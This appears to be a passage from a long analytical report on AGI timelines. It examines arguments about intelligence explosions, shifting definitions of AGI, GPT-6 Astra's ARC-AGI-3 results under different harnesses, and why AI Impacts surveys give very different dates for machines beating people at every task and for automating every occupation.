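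Experiments could impose a tighter limit. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from much smaller experiments, but nobody knows how far this will work for new ideas. Training runs can also take three months or more. When the AI Futures Project began to account for this time in August, its forecast of the step to superintelligence became somewhat slower.

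*The economics of recursive self-improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, asks whether AI is already good enough to keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues cite it as concluding that the productivity gains have not reached that threshold, although newer systems are probably approaching it. This is evidence against claims that an explosion has begun, but it doesn't show what would happen under full automation, when people would no longer slow AI's improvement of itself.

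### From research to other work

Even a very fast feedback loop in automated AI research might mostly produce AI that is good at AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for TED-AI and superintelligence depend on its model's translation from research ability to general ability, which it calls "very rough".

Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research early because it is digital, has many clear measures of success and is work the companies know well. Much other work lacks these advantages, which is a reason to doubt that its automation will follow quickly. An AI agent can change some code, run a test and learn from the result within minutes, whereas a biologist may wait weeks for a result that is hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general.

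Kokotajlo agrees that current AI needs far more data than people do to learn something new, but he thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data. He expects automated researchers to then invent systems that learn as efficiently as people. If they do, skill at coding doesn't have to transfer to law or biology, because the automated researchers would build a different AI that could learn those fields.

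This reply makes the defence more plausible but also more dependent on the self-sustaining speed-up, because someone still has to make the discovery. Everyday assistants lagged behind coding agents, which surprised Cotra. That lag is also some evidence against quick transfer.

### Physical work

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said he expected companies to automate AI research, then build superintelligence, and only then build robots in large numbers. He thought most people would still be doing their jobs in much the same way when the first superintelligence appeared. A milestone that includes physical work would therefore come after superintelligence, even on his fast timeline.

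He based his estimate of the further lag on the Second World War, when American car factories converted to making aircraft and raised output by orders of magnitude. He guessed that superintelligent managers could transform an economy about five times faster than people did then. His evidence was that the best industrialists are much faster than ordinary good ones, which suggests that humans aren't near the limit. When the interviewer asked how much regulation, lobbying and slow adoption would delay the transformation, he answered "Enormously", and said these delays were why it took a whole year in *AI 2027*.

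The wartime comparison shows that factories can switch products quickly when a government makes it a priority. But the wartime factories still relied on millions of human workers, and switching products is much easier than automating nearly all physical work. The factor of five is a guess about managers, but construction, mining and testing may determine the pace. Kokotajlo replies that superintelligence could begin by directing human workers through their phones, and that grass, which can double in a few weeks, proves much faster growth is possible. The grass example sets a physical limit but gives little idea of how soon anyone could approach it.

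### Erdil's case for decades

Erdil rejects most of this argument. In 2025, soon after *AI 2027* appeared, he gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with roughly a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

Erdil thinks forecasters underestimate a researcher's job by reducing it to writing code and reasoning about results. Real research is messy, so he doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general. Unlike the objection about transfer, his argument implies that general AI may well follow soon after automated research, but that both are further away than Kokotajlo believes.

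He also expected a shortage of computing power and data to stop any explosion driven by software alone. He gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He admitted that his arguments weren't very strong, and thought such an explosion was about as likely as not if they failed.

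His third objection is to the assumption that expert-level AI will be as cheap to run as today's AI, on which the estimate of 20 million automated researchers depends. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated that they were only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that require an agent. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work closer to what human brains evolved to do.

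Erdil and the AI Futures Project drew different conclusions from revenue trends. Erdil estimated that the world's remote work was worth about $20 trillion a year, and that Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate. But he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. The AI Futures Project started with AI companies' revenue at $20 billion, extrapolated growth of 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

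Events since then have favoured the faster view. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. But one company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, and the group expects a slowdown.

### How the lag moves a strict forecast

Many AI researchers also seem to expect long lags. One survey asked them to suppose that HLMI already existed, strictly defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans within two years, and a 60% chance within 30. If the probability rose evenly between those points, it would pass 50% after about 24 years.

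These machines could already do AI research better than people, so the answers suggest that most respondents didn't expect a fast, self-sustaining speed-up. Lifland gives a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the automated coder, a much earlier starting point. The AI Futures Project discounts such surveys because most experts don't seem to have thought deeply about forecasting AGI and their answers change a lot with the question's wording.

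The table shows how the April medians change if general human-level AI arrives exactly two years or exactly 15 years after the automated coder.

| Forecaster | Automated coder | General AI after 2 years | General AI after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2043 |
| Lifland | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2045 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland are two years apart on the automated coder, but the choice of lag moves either forecast by 13 years.

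The effect on the probability of arrival by a given year can be even larger. In August, Halstead gave a 60% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If his probability rises evenly between those dates, a two-year lag between the automated coder and general AI implies a 72% chance of general AI by January 2035. With a 15-year lag, the chance is zero, because the automated coder would have had to arrive by 2020. A forecaster who thought the two lags equally likely would give general AI a 36% chance of arriving by January 2035.

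## AGI as companies and their critics define it

A lag of two years or 15 means little unless we know which milestone it ends with. Most people call that milestone AGI, the term critics most often say has been redefined.

### From Goertzel to Altman

The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term AGI from 2002, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of its changing meanings. Goertzel wanted a book title and a name that would distinguish his field from research on AI built for a single task. His definition required a system to have some self-understanding and to be able to learn to solve problems its makers hadn't prepared it for. Legg and Marcus Hutter soon dropped the self-understanding requirement, because a machine might be intelligent without human mental processes.

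| Date | Definition | What it requires | How it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Goertzel | Some self-understanding and self-control; solves varied problems and learns to solve unforeseen ones | Starting point |
| By 2008 | Legg and Hutter, on intelligence in general | Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Looser than Goertzel's |
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Different: adds a comparison with humans, drops learning |
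| February 2023 | OpenAI | "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" | Different: vaguer, with no mention of work |
| Reported in 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI's contract | Can earn $100 billion in profits | Different: measures money |
| 2024 | Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Stricter than the charter about which humans to beat |
| 2025 | Sam Altman | "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields" | Looser than the charter |

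The history in jasmi.news concludes that definitions of AGI have moved towards what is measurable, practical and achievable. "Measurable" and "practical" are fair, but not every change made AGI easier to achieve. Goertzel set no level of ability, so a machine with fairly low ability might have met his definition if it could learn new kinds of problem. The charter requires machines that outperform people at most valuable work, which is a much higher level of ability.

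The clearest loosening is from OpenAI's charter to Altman's wording, which replaces "outperform humans" with "human level" and "most" work with "many fields", and drops autonomy. A system that met the charter's definition would almost certainly meet Altman's, but one that only matched people in law, medicine and programming could meet Altman's and fail the charter's. Since Altman runs OpenAI, this is better evidence of redefinition than Marcus's example, in which the supposedly later wording was actually the older one. But OpenAI kept the charter's definition as its official one, and journalists were still judging its models by it in September 2026.

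Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the term AGI because he finds it too "religious" and "sci-fi". He uses "powerful AI" instead and sets a demanding bar for it. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) recall in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that he suggested in 2024 that it might arrive as early as 2026. His forecast was short because he expected very fast progress, not because his definition was weak.

### A definition with money attached

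The meaning of AGI mattered most in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, because Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Many people suspected that this clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. Marcus ridicules the $100 billion profit test because Apple's iPhone would have passed it long ago. It is a poor test of intelligence, but as a contract term it protected Microsoft by making an early declaration harder, since OpenAI was still losing money.

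In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has achieved AGI. This changed who decides whether AGI has arrived, but not how strict the definition is.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that Altman has since questioned whether the term "AGI" is useful, while OpenAI continues to raise money on the promise of building it. Altman's doubts don't redefine the term, but an investor who hears the promise without a definition can't tell whether the company has kept it.

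### Claims that AGI has arrived

People who say AGI is already here use very different criteria. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the claim in 2023, arguing that the best language models could competently do almost any information task that can be posed in ordinary language and has measurable results. Marcus replied that the models couldn't reliably write a biography without making things up. In April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that he thought OpenAI's o3 model was AGI. He asked readers how much smarter they had expected AGI to be, a standard that depends on each reader's expectations.

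One common argument for calling current systems AGI is that they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones checks this argument against five kinds of definition and one position that rejects the question.

| What the definition measures | Are current systems AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position on a ladder of capabilities | No |
| Profile of human mental abilities | No |
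| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Unclear without evidence from the labour market |
| Nothing, because AGI isn't a yes-or-no matter | No verdict |

The claim therefore holds only under the kind of definition its supporters had in mind. Google DeepMind's scale, for example, puts leading models at its first level, "Emerging AGI", and puts what most people mean by AGI at a higher level, "Competent AGI". Someone who quoted only the name of the first level could announce that AGI had arrived.

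The exercise is limited because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The verdict against current systems' ability to learn new skills was based partly on a top score of 24% in a 2025 puzzle competition. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on a newer test from the same series, so at least that verdict should be reassessed.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. After Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" and left open whether it had begun with Astra, with the model before it or with the one to follow (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Because Brockman's claim applies equally to all three models, it can't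 rest on a measurement of any of them. Bauschard, in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), reads it as a claim about history, noting that the first smartphone began an era without having every feature of later phones.

OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-6 Astra made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI's charter requires both autonomy and superiority to humans at most valuable work, and the published results mainly concern autonomy. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. None of these scores measures how often it outperforms a human worker. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. EconoTimes (2026) observes that this leaves open whether the model meets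 the company's own definition.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Much of the excitement about Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the AI has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. People can solve all the games. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A common failure was to work out what a single move did but misjudge how the whole game worked.

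Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two of them:

- The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Astra scored 62.7%.
- The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's own reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 99.9%.

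The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The second harness may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, who can also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Memory made an even bigger difference when Astra spent less effort on reasoning. At the medium setting, Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the second. Anyone who uses the test as evidence of AGI has to say whether they mean the model alone or the model with the software around it.

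ARC Prize does not claim that either score amounts to AGI. Its reason, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, is that the games are closed and deterministic, while the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that met this definition should match people on ARC-AGI-3, but a system could master the games and still be very slow to learn how to manage a shop. A perfect score is therefore a weaker milestone than AGI as ARC Prize defines it.

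Astra's result is still good evidence of progress in one part of general intelligence. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so it didn't succeed just by trying more moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model was probably a real advance, but suspected it would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He said the key unknown was how robust its new abilities were.

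### Two strict definitions

Marcus's 2023 definition of AGI requires human-level resourcefulness and reliability. He based it on conversations with Goertzel and Legg, and says both approved it. One example he and Davis gave was working as a competent cook in any kitchen, which requires a body. The definition is demanding but contains no measurements, so two people could disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

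Marcus later helped write a definition that includes measurements. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the breadth and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. The 33 researchers based their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on tests of human ability. They divide intelligence into ten broad abilities, and each of those into narrower skills with example tasks. Each broad ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

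| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

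The definition excludes physical skills, so it is looser than Marcus's cook example. It also differs from economic definitions because the tests cover basic abilities and not professional know-how, so a system could score 100% without knowing how to do any particular job.

Anyone can grade a model by trying the tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. Their website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the remaining 43% newer systems have covered.

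The total can also mislead because, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects, adding up the scores lets strength in one area make up for a complete absence in another. GPT-5 gets 57% even though it scores zero for storing new long-term memories. If we instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, a single zero would make the total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem, warning that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

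Their standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything the tests cover, not merely someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short on calculus or musical judgement. The complaint that some definitions of AGI exclude most humans therefore partly applies here, although each skill is one that many educated people have.

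### What strict definitions do to the dates

A strict definition can come with a near-term forecast. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 researchers, gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

He reached this view by considering each missing ability separately. On one test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models rose from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close this gap, along with those in hearing, speed and working memory. Models did little better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible, but the two writers expect improvement there too. Long-term memory is the exception because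 it needs a breakthrough, which they think could be about as large as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024.

A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. The score rose by 30 percentage points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate it would pass 95% in about September 2028. But two scores are very little to extrapolate from, and the remaining points may be the hardest to gain.

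The 95% threshold also weakens the milestone. Avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts, is worth only four points, so a model could score 96% while failing that part completely. Such a model would meet the milestone in Khoja's forecast but clearly fail Marcus's requirement of human-level reliability. Although Marcus helped write the same paper, readers can infer little from Khoja's 50% forecast about the chance of AGI in Marcus's sense by 2028.

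Khoja and Hiscott contrast their conclusion with Karpathy's October 2025 estimate that AGI was about a decade away. They caution at the start that their definition may not be what he has in mind, but conclude that AI will plausibly meet it "much sooner than the decade-long timelines suggested by some in the field". Their definition leaves out physical work, which Karpathy thinks AGI should include, so some of the difference between their dates probably comes from the definition.

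The lowest forecasts come from sceptics who require still more of AGI. In 2025, one sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. The sceptic's definition requires AI to be as reliable, adaptable and original as a person, and to learn from as few examples. The sceptic argued that language models mostly memorise, that the benefits of making them larger are shrinking, and that a new approach would be very unlikely to go from an idea to a working AGI in seven years.

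Part of that case now looks weaker. The sceptic said language models were sure to fail at tasks such as playing an unfamiliar video game, but Astra has since solved nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3 with one of the two harnesses. Language models are also a counterexample to the argument about new approaches, since they went from a few little-known papers in 2018 to gold-medal performance in mathematics competitions seven years later. The sceptic replies that rapid progress doesn't have to reach AGI, which is true but doesn't justify such a low number.

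A probability under 0.1% requires extreme confidence in the reasoning behind it. This sceptic was a little over 95% sure of the figure. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and AGI would then have a 10% chance of arriving within seven years, that possibility alone contributes 0.5%, five times the sceptic's upper limit. A strict definition can justify a much lower probability than Khoja's, but it can't by itself bring the probability close to zero.

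### Moving the goalposts

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* offers a good defence of raising the bar after AI passes a test, which enthusiasts complain that sceptics always do. Passing a test can show us what the test left out. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to think to play chess, since only people could play it. Then programmers built strong chess programs that worked quite differently, which showed that chess didn't require general intelligence. Likewise, few people expected a model to pass a school biology exam mainly by combining shallow reasoning with vast knowledge, until GPT-4 did.

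The blog concludes that if each success reveals further parts of the problem, people who extrapolate from current abilities will tend to expect AGI too soon. It adds that they may also overestimate the time until AI can do particular tasks, because a task may turn out not to need general intelligence.

This defence is reasonable for any one test, but someone who uses it every time can never be proved wrong. Sceptics can avoid that by committing to their tests in advance. At the end of 2024, Marcus agreed on ten tasks for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Soon afterwards, in his reply to Huang, he gave Astra one or two points out of ten, according to Business Today. If those points refer to the same ten tasks, his count has risen from zero, and he can't dismiss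 the completed tasks without abandoning his own standard.

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice as AI has improved, and says openly that its tests must advance with the technology. The tests are meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and ARC Prize's definition of AGI, so a new test doesn't change the definition. ARC Prize would be moving the goalposts only if it had promised that passing an earlier test would establish AGI. For the same reason, we should judge a forecast about ARC-AGI-3 by that test, even if ARC Prize releases a harder one before the forecast date.

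### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the question that both sides are trying to answer, arguing that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects on the world. If they are right, companies and governments shouldn't treat the arrival of AGI, or an announcement of it, as a signal to act. A test explosion settles whether a country has a nuclear weapon, but people can dispute a company's announcement of AGI for years while the economy carries on much as before.

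This argument works well against the claim that a system like Astra changes everything on the day someone calls it AGI. It is less convincing against forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development, because that could produce a fairly sudden change. But those forecasters have a specific threshold in mind, the automation of AI research, which they can name without mentioning AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI that can do all of AI research as a separate milestone that could come before or after AGI.

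Aguilera Briones gives a different reason for keeping a definition. Contracts, regulations and company valuations already refer to AGI, so someone has to decide when it has arrived, and whoever chooses the definition has power over that decision. The paper recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who checks whether a system meets it and who may revise it. On that view, AGI can be an important legal milestone even if nothing special happens to the technology at that point.

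For people preparing for risks, Narayanan and Kapoor's advice seems sound. OpenAI says Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, meaning it can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. The company restricted those abilities to a small group of users while Marcus and Huang were still arguing about whether the model was AGI.

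## Tasks or occupations in surveys of AI researchers

Marcus and Altman define AGI differently, but they also disagree about much else in AI, so comparing their forecasts can't isolate the effect of wording. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has isolated it in surveys of AI researchers since 2016 by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. In every survey, the change in wording moved the median date by more than 50 years, in the opposite direction from the one the definitions imply.

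### The two questions

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2022 and 2023 surveys. For the 2023 survey, they contacted researchers who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 took part. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 774 answered one about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead.

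High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, whatever the occupation, machines "could be built to carry out the task" with better results and at lower cost than people. Both questions excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither milestone requires employers to have replaced any workers.

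Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i's curve gives for year t, the average for n people is:

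F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which may not be the 50% date of many individual respondents. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it a 10% chance, the published date would be 2047, even though nobody gave a 50% chance by that year.

### Four surveys, two sets of dates

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
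|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the primary report on the latest survey, came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, which gives both dates, says the survey's organisers are still unsure why the two dates are so far apart.

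The gap in years is smaller at lower probabilities. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% level. Measured from 2023, however, FAOL was 3.5 times as far away as HLMI at the 10% level and 3.9 times as far away at the 50% level. The wording seems to multiply the time to the milestone by a fairly constant factor across the whole forecast.

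The FAOL date is also much less stable. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Little more than a year after that, the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. This is partly because the average FAOL curve is so flat. In the 2023 survey, it took 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, while the HLMI curve took 20 years. If all respondents had raised their probabilities by five percentage points, the 50% date would have moved by about two and a half years for HLMI and ten years for FAOL.

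Comparing probabilities for a single year avoids this problem. HLMI had a 50% chance of being achieved by 2047. A straight line between the two published points for FAOL gives it about a 15% chance by the same year, though the real curve may have been somewhat higher. On these figures, HLMI was still roughly three times as likely as FAOL.

### Why strictness can't explain the gap

An occupation seems to be either one complicated task or a collection of tasks. The FAOL definition even calls an occupation "the task". So if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. HLMI would then guarantee FAOL, and by the nesting rule HLMI couldn't be more probable than FAOL by any date. Yet the respondents' answers imply that HLMI is more probable. FAOL is arguably also easier to reach because its definition requires only that the machines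 "could be built".

Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But random assignment should produce two groups with similar views, and chance is very unlikely to produce such a large gap in four consecutive surveys.

The survey's actual wording makes the gap hard to explain. Under the weaker wording that Sarma and colleagues attribute to the survey, automating all occupations would be the stricter milestone, which would explain the gap.

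The same reversal appears for a single job. Before answering about FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. Their estimate for the AI researcher was later than the estimate for any of the 39 specific tasks in another part of the survey. One of those tasks, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, was expected to be 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Together, the two groups therefore expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2047, but not to surpass AI researchers at their job until after 2050.

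The late date for the mathematical problem could be consistent with the HLMI date, since nobody knows whether humans can solve the remaining Millennium Prize problems. That reason doesn't explain the late date for AI research, which people already do.

### What might explain it

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they identify several differences between the questions.

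Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Perhaps the FAOL group allowed for wars or other disasters that would set AI back. If both groups had the same event in mind, disruption would have to prevent or delay it in 70% of the futures in which it would otherwise have arrived by 2047 to lower its probability by that year from 50% to 15%. Few people expect disasters on that scale within 24 years, so this can probably explain only a small part of the gap.

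The FAOL group also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when that would happen. Someone who had just answered 2100 for that job couldn't consistently give an earlier date for all jobs. The HLMI group had instead considered four of the 39 tasks, which included folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. If each group treated its examples as typical, the HLMI group would have pictured a much easier target.

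This explanation would give some reason to prefer the later date, because people who have considered the hardest jobs are less likely to overlook obstacles. But a few vivid examples of difficult work might make people too pessimistic about other jobs. The explanation also doesn't account for the late date given to AI research, one of the examples.

Researchers could partly test the effect of the examples with existing data, since AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers. The survey chose each person's four tasks at random. If people who saw harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI, the examples must have influenced how they understood "every task".

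**Physical work.** In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers suggested that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. The HLMI date would then be closer to a forecast for remote jobs. But some of the 39 tasks were physical, such as installing the wiring in a house, though many respondents would not have seen a physical task among their four. More importantly, AI research involves very little physical work, so this explanation doesn't account for the late date respondents gave for automating it.

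Respondents may have forecast when people would lose their jobs to AI, because the phrase "full automation of labor" (FAOL) suggests this, even though they were told to consider only feasibility. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether they really expect society to have AI that is better at everything and leave it unused for generations. No respondent gave dates for both milestones, so no individual necessarily expects this. But if the FAOL forecasts measured adoption, they would imply that society would wait about 70 years to use machines that were better and cheaper than workers. The productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing took only two to four decades, so a 70-year delay would need a stronger cause than slow adoption, such as laws protecting human jobs.

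Researchers may take "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, like the examples in the survey. A job also involves deciding what needs doing, coping with vague or changing expectations and taking responsibility for the result over months or years. An AI that could do every task anyone thought to specify might still be unable to do the whole job.

This explanation best fits the answers about AI research. Respondents know that job best, and they may be especially aware of the parts that are hard to specify. If they did understand "task" this way, they were forecasting a weaker milestone than the HLMI definition describes, and critics would be right that the earlier date doesn't represent a strict standard of human-level generality. But the evidence is indirect. A better test would be to give the same people both questions and ask them to explain any difference in their answers.

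Changes between surveys also suggest that people didn't reach their HLMI dates by considering tasks one at a time. The 2016 survey asked about 18 specific tasks. In 2023, respondents gave later dates for 15 of them and earlier dates for three, yet their date for HLMI was 14 years earlier. They may have answered the broad question from a general impression of how fast AI was advancing.

### Asking for years or probabilities

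The answer format also had a large effect, even when the definition of HLMI stayed the same. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. For those given fixed years and asked for probabilities, it was 34 years away, in 2057. Changing the answer format doubled the wait, while changing "every task" to "every occupation" nearly quadrupled it. The 2047 date combines both formats.

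One possible reason is that people use round numbers differently in the two formats. Someone asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years can write 20% without considering when the chance would reach 50%, while someone asked for the year of a 50% chance has to choose a year and might choose one that is easy to imagine. Whatever the cause, many respondents evidently don't have a settled forecast that they would give in answer to any reasonable question.

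The surveys may still be better at measuring changes in opinion than at giving exact dates, because most of the questions stay the same from one survey to the next. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022, so the shift towards earlier dates between those surveys was too large for an ordinary difference in format to hide.

Distant dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement. For example, the fitted curves always reach 100% eventually, so they can't represent someone who thinks FAOL may never happen. For people whose last question was about the chance within 50 years (by 2073), the curve around 2116 is an extrapolation.

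The 2016 results show that the way answers are summarized can also affect the forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists median answers for FAOL of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The 50% answer corresponds to 2116, 20 years earlier than the 2136 date from the averaged curves. The question format probably explains some of the difference, since respondents who gave years tended to give earlier dates.

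A reanalysis of the 2023 survey combined the HLMI and FAOL answers and got a 50% date of 2073. Combining them uses more of the data than taking either set alone, but it averages answers to questions that people seem to have understood differently. The combined date may therefore describe a milestone that few respondents to either question had in mind.

### Who answered

An unrepresentative sample could make both dates too early or too late, but it couldn't easily create the gap between them, because both groups came from the same pool. About 15% of the people contacted took part in 2023. In 2024 the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10%), then removed people they had invited by mistake.

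Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team paid participants, sent reminders and described the topic vaguely so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be much more likely to respond. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. 90% answered even the most skipped question, which was about how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher.

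Some groups were still underrepresented. In 2023, people whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in 2024, because their employers now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. The high expectations of Anthropic's staff suggest that including more people from these companies would also make the forecast dates earlier. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field.

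Even a perfect sample of AI researchers wouldn't be a sample of skilled forecasters. Respondents know the technology but may know much less about how economies or governments would affect its development. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are "highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

### Quoting only one date

VentureBeat's headline uses the HLMI forecast, and FAOL appears only in the body of the article. A former AI Impacts employee observed that most people who report on the surveys mention only HLMI. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2047, and gave the automation of every occupation a 50% chance by 2116. Reporting either forecast alone would be accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would have a very different idea of what researchers expect than one who saw only the second.

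A writer who quotes only the HLMI date has chosen the question that produced the earlier answer. The effect is similar to choosing a weaker milestone, even though HLMI's definition is no weaker than FAOL's. A sceptic who quotes only the FAOL date, 2116, is likewise choosing the question that produced the later answer.

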